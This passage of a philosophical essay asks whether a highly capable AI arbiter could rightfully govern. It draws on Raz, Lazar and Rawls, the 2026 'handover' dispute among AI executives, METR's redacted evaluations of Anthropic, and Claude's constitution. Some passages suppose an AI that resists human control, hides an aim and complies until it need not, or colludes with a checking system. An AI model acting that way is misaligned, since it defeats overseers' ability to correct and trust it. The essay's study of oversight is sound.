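Preventing another ten floods would not restore the dismissed hydrologist's right to control the gates, but people downstream should keep listening to her forecasts while they try to get the gates back. A more careful vote on the nephew's appointment would not teach him anything about rivers. People downstream may have to let him operate the gates until they can replace him, but they should prepare for floods in the meantime.

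Arneson might disagree about the dismissed hydrologist. If her staying would save many lives, and letting an official ignore a dismissal would do no greater harm, his view supports her right to stay. But for most people who think she should leave, doubts about her forecasts are not the reason.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. Some of their statements were about whether AI would decide well, and others were about whether it would have any right to decide.

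*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) helped start the argument. It describes "handover" as an outcome in which humanity survives but cedes control of its future to AI, and reports that many people in San Francisco see this as one of the better possibilities. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if people had first satisfied themselves that it was aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Alexander's condition addresses the question of benevolence but not the question of consent.

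An essay in Forethought's newsletter makes a case closer to Arneson's, based on results. It argues that if people hand over control to AI systems, they should choose ones that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, because otherwise the systems might lock in the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century. The essay leaves room for the view that handing over control would be bad in any case.

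Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, based *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on a lecture he gave at Harvard that October. The title refers to what he sees as a widespread belief in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he told the audience (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Someone could accept this prediction and still think that AI would govern badly and have no right to govern.

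Ball's own objection is mainly about the right to decide. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," Ball said in the lecture. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), an August post, argues that people should keep their autonomy in using AI "even if this sometimes trades off with both security and economic growth." This resembles Raz's independence condition, since it allows that people might do worse by some measures when they decide for themselves. But Ball conceded in the lecture that if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window," as The Harvard Crimson reported.

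Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said in November that offering people a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if they "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" in exchange, according to The Straits Times. He was objecting to the loss of control, since his example assumes that the AI system does cure cancer. At a conference the same month, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea," Castro reported.

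Responding to Anthropic's mathematical breakthrough, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." It is unclear from that sentence whether he fears that AI would rule badly or thinks it has no right to rule.

Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a view common inside Anthropic favored giving superintelligent systems some decision-making power. On this view, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. "Irrational" fits a failure to trust a source that has earned trust. Calling the refusal unethical requires a further argument, such as Arneson's, that it would harm other people.

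Mills quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge," even if people made worse decisions.

Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that neither efficiency nor security was worth giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and described his view on automating particular tasks as "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). His examples included driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software end to end. He wrote that more autonomy for AI would be desirable in many such cases and would save a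 lot of lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Castro reported that Amodei also compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thought efficiency couldn't justify either.

Amodei can consistently trust AI with a task because it does the task well and still deny that it has a right to govern. Altman and Ball also deny that AI has this right, and Wang's statement suggests a similar view.

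But some decisions are hard to classify as either a task or a part of government. Mills reports that Amodei, in a 2024 essay, described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans." Amodei added that this could be based on human values. Leaving a system that decides everyone's income would be harder than getting out of a self-driving car. Running a laboratory is less like government. Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists, but a university could presumably dismiss them from that role, as the town dismissed its hydrologist.

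Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputes Amodei's denial, arguing that one can reasonably infer support for handover from his writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Amodei's sincerity matters for judging Anthropic, but it has no bearing on whether a wise AI system would have a right to decide.

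Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, questions the legitimacy of the AI companies themselves. Amodei wants democratic processes to govern AI, but Lovely points out that nobody voted for the project of building machines that could replace people. The same objection applies to OpenAI and Meta. If it is right, the companies may already be deciding for everyone else without the right to do so, even if they never give an AI system formal power.

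Amodei accused some unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that none of the companies has a workable alternative to handover. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as handover is not to build superintelligent systems. If that is right, the executives' agreement that AI should not govern may have little effect. Ball warned in his August post that people can lose power even while they still vote. A legislature could keep its legal right to reject an AI system's advice long after its members had lost the ability to form their own view.

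## What people must be able to know about an authority over them

The assembly's members don't know that the system is wise and may never find out, which makes it hard for them to trust it. Several philosophers think their ignorance also takes away any right the system might have to decide for other people. These philosophers accept some version of a *publicity condition*, which requires that people under an authority be able to tell that it holds and uses its power rightfully.

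### An authority that nobody can identify

In a hypothetical case, ten AI systems offer to settle constitutional questions, and the members can't tell them apart. One system is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the other nine only guess. A member who gets 70% right on her own would do better by obeying the accurate system, so it seems to pass Raz's main test for authority. But she doesn't know which one it is, and if she obeys one at random, she can expect to get only 54% right (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5), which is worse than the 70% she would get by ignoring all ten.

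In 2006 Raz added the condition that an authority must be *knowable*, meaning that a reasonable inquiry could establish that it is legitimate. He reasoned that an authority is supposed to help people act on reasons they already have, and that they can reliably use it for this only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority. Otherwise they obey the right body only by luck. The inquiry should be more thorough when people stand to gain more from obeying the authority.

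To meet this condition, people need evidence that they do better by obeying the authority and that the matter isn't one they should decide for themselves. They don't need to understand the authority's reasoning.

In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) gives three reasons to doubt that people can get this evidence. One depends on the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. A person may believe that a tall ladder is steady but not accept this until she has tested it, because a fall would be so bad. Placani argues that Raz's test supports only acceptance. If the members of a yacht club do better by treating the board's rules as binding, they have a reason to act as if the board had authority, but not necessarily to believe that it does. Raz has a good reply, that doing better in this way is normally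 what gives the board its authority, so evidence that the members do better is also evidence that the board has authority.

Placani's second objection is harder to answer. People may be unable to compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves, and Raz conceded that it may then be undetermined whether they are under the authority at all. Even perfect evidence of the system's wisdom wouldn't show whether it matters more for the assembly to get the best constitution, as with a dose of medicine, or to choose it themselves, as with a husband.

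Placani also complains that Raz never fully explains the "right reason" that an authority is supposed to help people follow. To tell whether an authority helps, people need some idea of what a better decision would be, and they often disagree about that. The assembly faces the credentials problem again here, because a member who could check how the system weighs the security of minorities would hardly need its advice.

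### Citizens who will never be convinced

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, asks whether knowability is a separate condition of authority in Raz's account and finds passages that point both ways. In his 2006 article, Raz says that authorities must be knowable to exist. But he also holds that a government founded on sound principles has authority over citizens who reject those principles, such as Nazis and religious extremists, whom people need a government to control.

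One way to reconcile these passages relies on Raz's remark that people of normal capacities can "in principle" understand that a sound principle is justified. Kirby doubts that this helps. Suppose that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory were true, and that John Rawls had studied it at length and still found no good reason to believe it. It is unclear in what sense Rawls could have known that it was true.

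Kirby concludes that Raz must choose whether to require that people be able to form a reliable belief in an authority's legitimacy. With this requirement, people still rely on their own judgment when they obey, but the authority has no power over anyone whom no inquiry would convince. Without it, the government keeps its authority over the extremists but can't say that their obedience rests on their own judgment.

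The assembly would face the same choice with citizens who insist that nobody can be wise without having been a child. If no evidence could change their minds, the stricter version of Raz's view would leave them outside the system's authority while their neighbors were under it, which is unworkable in a constitution.

Raz also allows people to rely on testimony. Someone who can't fully understand why a principle is justified may still learn from others that it is. An arbiter whose reasoning no one can understand could therefore be knowable in Raz's sense, if reliable witnesses could confirm that it decides well.

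### The secret litter constables

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), Lazar asks for more than Raz does and uses the main terms differently. Lazar calls power *legitimate* when its holders keep within the limits on its use, and says someone has *authority* if they have the right to exercise power. A properly appointed judge who takes bribes has authority but uses it illegitimately. Lazar's "authority" is closer to what the assembly is asking about, which is the right to decide.

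Lazar thinks both depend on publicity, and gives three arguments. The simplest is about accountability. People must be able to tell that officials have broken the rules before they can challenge those officials and eventually replace them.

The argument from equality starts from the fact that power places some people above others. Citizens restore some equality when they set limits on how officials may use that power. But relations between people depend partly on how those people understand them, so Lazar concludes that someone who can't tell whether she is being treated as an equal isn't being treated as one. This seems too strong. An examiner who marks anonymous papers fairly in private does treat the candidates as equals. But the candidates have no assurance of this, which gives them reason to feel at the examiner's mercy.

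The political philosopher Thomas Christiano explains better why assurance matters. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he points out that people disagree about justice, make mistakes about it, and tend to favor their own interests, so anyone in power may sincerely believe that he treats everyone equally when he doesn't. Christiano argues that people therefore have a fundamental interest in being able to see that institutions treat them as equals. A person of normal abilities who makes a reasonable effort should be able to confirm this without knowing everything.

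In his third argument, Lazar compares authorizing an official to consenting. Consent means little if the person giving it doesn't know what she is consenting to, and she must be able to change her mind. Other people also need to know that she has consented. If a woman lends her car to a friend while she is abroad, a neighbor who sees him drive it away has reason to stop him unless he can show that she agreed.

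To show what secrecy does to authority, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 special litter constables. A computer chooses them at random, tells each of them privately, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger says he is one of them and orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. He is telling the truth, but he can't prove it, and neither can anyone else. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority.

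Nobody can blame you for walking away from the constable, whether he lacks authority or has it and you merely have an excellent excuse for ignoring him. If a record of his appointment turned up a week later, it might seem that you should have obeyed all along, but the difference between the two views has little practical importance. Likewise, if the assembly's system has a right to decide but nobody can detect it, nobody can blame citizens for ignoring the system.

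### Rules that people can call their own

Other arguments focus on the reasons for a decision. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He also held that power holders should be able to defend their use of power with reasons accessible to everyone. Rost explains that Jürgen Habermas required law to come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. An AI system could fail Rawls's requirement of accessible reasons because nobody understands its reasoning, and Habermas's requirement because it isn't a member of the community that is supposed to hold the discussion.

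Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari apply similar ideas to courts and government agencies that use machine learning. They argue that officials must base each decision on reasons that connect the law to the particular case, and that the people affected must have access to those reasons. Police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports cars often speed, even if she was speeding. A system that classifies people by their statistical resemblance to others may be relying on something like the second kind of reason, and if nobody can see inside the system, the driver can't find out whether it did.

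*A Public Conception of Political Authority* instead demands that an authority act "in our name" rather than merely for us. In Exodus 24, the Israelites promise to obey God's laws, and on the traditional interpretation they do so before they know what the laws are. The chapter calls this arrangement tyrannical, even though the laws are presumably just, the people have consented, and everyone may have had an equal say, because the laws don't reflect the Israelites' own view of the world and so aren't really theirs.

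The assembly would come close to this if it promised to adopt whatever the system recommended. But the chapter also allows a faithful representative to depart from what citizens say they want if the decision follows from their deeper outlook. A wise system might be very good at working out what follows from that outlook, and the citizens would then have to take the system's word that the twenty-five-year rule did.

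### Reasons, reliability and appointment

These writers want people to know different things about an authority. Rawls wants the reasons for using power to be accessible, whereas Raz wants people to have evidence that the decider is reliable. The litter constables lack something else, a public record of their appointment.

The assembly's system does worst on reasons. It has shown everyone its full reasoning, but Rawls wanted citizens to be able to assess a justification, and they can't assess this one. The members could offer reasons of their own, such as that old laws outlive their purpose. This might satisfy Rawls, who cared whether power was justifiable and not what led someone to propose a rule. But neither these reasons nor the system's own short explanation would justify choosing twenty-five years in particular.

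Lazar wouldn't accept any substitute reasons. A justification can show that a decision was acceptable, but not how the decision-maker reached it or whether they had the right to make it.

The system could do better on reliability. The assembly could publish every test question, the system's answers and the scores, and let anyone repeat the tests. Citizens would then have the same evidence as the members. That evidence might be quite good for budget forecasts, but it would remain weak for questions of value despite being public.

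An arbiter's appointment is the easiest thing to make public, and even an arbiter whose reasoning no one can understand could meet this requirement. The assembly could vote in open session, publish the terms, and put the record in a library. But it could appoint a fool in the same way, so the publicity condition must require more than a public appointment.

Lazar's comparison with consent suggests that a public appointment isn't enough. A patient can give informed consent to an operation without understanding surgery, but she should know how likely it is to go wrong. To authorize the system in an informed way, citizens need a similar estimate of its reliability, based on public evidence.

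People must also be able to withdraw their consent. Citizens could dismiss an arbiter that advised them every year, but nobody could withdraw authorization from a permanent rule, not even people born after the assembly voted. Any permanent rule has this problem, even one that people wrote for reasons anyone can understand, such as the German rule on human dignity. Defenders of such rules usually argue that each generation can still see why the rule is good. The assembly's successors couldn't argue this about a term of exactly twenty-five years.

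### Explaining the system instead of the decision

Lazar thinks officials can meet the publicity condition without explaining every decision to everyone. They can instead explain the system that makes the decisions, provided a reasonably competent citizen could then determine that the system works within its limits and that someone had the right to set it up.

People can learn much of what they need to know about an authority without following any single piece of its reasoning. Citizens can ask which rules a system applies. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated program sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits, and an explanation of how it worked revealed that it averaged their incomes improperly. Citizens can also ask what data developers used to build the system. They can test whether the decision changes when they alter a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a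 person's race, and whether the result is stable when they make small changes to the facts. And they can demand a record of who chose the system and who gave those people the power to choose it.

The assembly could do nearly all of this. But Lazar says the right level of explanation depends on how much is at stake in a single decision and on what is feasible. For a parking fine, both considerations favor explaining the system. The stakes of a permanent constitutional rule are high enough to warrant an explanation of the decision itself, but none is available.

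Lazar also wants citizens to have some access to their representatives' reasons, because a community without it governs itself less fully. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope, and by luck does very well, isn't as self-determining as someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A wise arbiter, though, wouldn't depend on luck. A person who follows a good doctor's orders seems more in charge of her life than one who follows an astrologer's, even if neither understands the advice. So evidence that an arbiter is reliable can make up for part of the missing understanding, but probably not all of it.

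Some people object that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has advantages that political power often lacks. Researchers can test a drug in randomized trials, and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who share their goal of recovery. The assembly can't run a trial of constitutions, and it also needs to find out whether the system's goals match the country's.

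### Human deciders are opaque too

Critics argue that if opacity destroys legitimacy, human government has never been legitimate, because human reasoning is opaque too. Nobody can directly observe how a judge reaches a decision. People often invent reasons for their decisions afterward, and sometimes they can't give any. For example, a police officer who picks a suspect out of a crowd may be able to say only that he recognizes the man.

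Lazar answers that a court can satisfy publicity by showing what procedure it followed, what evidence it admitted, what rationale it gave, and whether it treated similar cases alike, even if no one can know what the judge was privately thinking. AI systems could in principle provide explanations of this kind too.

This is a good answer for most systems in use today, but the assembly's arbiter differs from a judge. If a judge rules against a defendant because he dislikes her face, and then writes an opinion full of respectable arguments, an appeals court doesn't need to discover his motive. It can read the arguments and overturn the ruling if they are bad. Even a sincere statement of the arbiter's reasons wouldn't help an appeals court, because the court couldn't tell whether the reasons were good.

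### Whether rulers and ruled need comparable minds

Rost thinks these difficulties arise because theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind. Nobody has needed to state this assumption because it has always been true. Rawls assumes that citizens can follow the justifications they hear, Pettit that they can tell which interference is arbitrary, and Raz that they can assess an authority's record.

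Rost adds that checks on an authority normally work separately but fail together when its overseers' minds are not comparable to its own. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else, so if one check is weak, the others hold. If an arbiter were far more capable than anyone overseeing it, legislators wouldn't understand its answers and might not know when to replace it.

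The claim seems largely right, but most citizens already can't follow a central bank's models. They depend on economists, journalists and opposition politicians who can, and who have reasons to speak up when something is wrong. In practice, government has needed enough people who can understand the rulers and whom everyone else has some reason to believe. An arbiter would threaten this arrangement if its reasoning exceeded the understanding of every human expert, rather than only that of ordinary citizens.

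Religious thinkers have long asked why people should obey a God whose reasons they can't grasp. Their answers are of limited help here because, in practice, human priests and judges interpreted divine law, and people could argue with them.

Fixed terms are a more effective check on an arbiter people can't understand than Rost's account suggests. A legislature could let an arbiter's mandate expire after six years without understanding any of its decisions or knowing whether the arrangement had worked, as long as the arbiter couldn't prevent it. But people who know nothing about an arbiter's performance would be as likely to dismiss a good one as a bad one.

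Rost considers the objection that the standards guarantee the result because they come from theories about human rulers. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, for example, while the secret COMPAS program does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards don't condemn everything, but it can't show that they are fair to a ruler unlike any human. Someone like Arneson, who judges rulers only by results, would say they aren't. But that view also needs an independent way to assess the results, and so faces Rost's regress about measures of success.

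### Relying on a few specialists

If citizens can't examine an authority themselves, perhaps a few people can do it for them. Lazar accepts this where secrecy is necessary. An army can't publish how its AI systems choose targets, but it can explain this in a secure room to the representatives citizens have entrusted to oversee it.

AI companies have begun to try something similar. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and to be independent of the company they evaluate, which rules out owning shares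 in it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

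Readers can't check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide.

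The public still learned something it couldn't have found out alone. In its public report in August, Anthropic described AI's speedup of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

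People who rely on METR have to judge it the way novices judge any expert. Its willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public offers some reassurance, since approval from an evaluator that approved everything would be worthless. In May, METR (2026) published a review in which it had originally concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the claim of very low risk from automated research.

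The terms of access are less reassuring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers were free to say so. The February report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Lazar's army explains itself to overseers whom the public has chosen, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decided what it could publish.

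A better contract could fix some of this, but specialists' judgment may still be hard to follow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine. METR's experience supports this. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but the public can't find out whether they would have.

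But METR had an easier task than anyone who tried to vouch for the assembly's arbiter. Its staff could read the documents and talk to the people who wrote them. The public couldn't see this evidence because it was secret, and giving a few people access can solve that problem. If no human can follow the arbiter's reasoning, specialists with access still can't tell the public whether it is sound. They could still run tests, look for hidden aims and confirm who had access to the system. Their testimony about these checks might eventually be enough for citizens who accept Raz's condition, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks citizens are owed reasons.

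### Relying on other AI systems

An AI system that could follow the arbiter's argument might be able to report whether it was sound. Rost mentions that several superintelligent systems with different goals could check one another, and thinks this might help prevent domination and a single catastrophic failure. But these checks wouldn't give citizens reasons they could understand, because the checking system's reasoning would be as hard to follow as the arbiter's.

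Citizens with good grounds to trust the checker might still learn from it that the arbiter was reliable. The assembly could test the checker by planting flaws in arguments that people can judge and counting how many it found, though this has the same limits as planting questions for the arbiter. The members would also need evidence that the checker doesn't share the arbiter's mistakes and that the two aren't cooperating.

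A less capable checker would be easier to verify, since people could read its work, but it would miss more. Overseeing the arbiter through a chain of increasingly capable systems might satisfy Raz if every stage were very reliable. But Christiano's citizen, who makes a reasonable effort to see that she is treated as an equal, would see only that one machine had approved another.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

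Anthropic's new constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, includes an idea much like knowability. The document describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants Claude to have. It asks Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence *they* have, which may be much less than Claude has.

The constitution applies this to cases in which Claude believes that resisting human control would do good. Claude might be confident of this and might even be right. Anthropic still asks it not to resist, because people can't yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to tell a justified rebellion from a disastrous one. Claude doesn't have to doubt its own reasoning in every such case. Anthropic acknowledges that never resisting means giving up some good outcomes, and accepts that.

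For Raz, whether someone has authority depends partly on what people can know. The constitution uses what people can know to limit what Claude may do, so Claude may not act against human oversight even when it is certain that it is right. This is a sensible rule for an arbiter too. It answers part of Pettit's worry about the kind master, because a system that followed it would accept correction even when it was sure that people were wrong.

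But people also need evidence that the system follows the rule. A system with a hidden aim could endorse every word of the constitution and comply until it no longer had to. The rule is needed because people lack evidence about the system, and the rule can't supply that evidence. If the assembly's arbiter took the rule seriously, it might recommend the twenty-five-year rule and add that the members didn't yet have good enough grounds to make it permanent.
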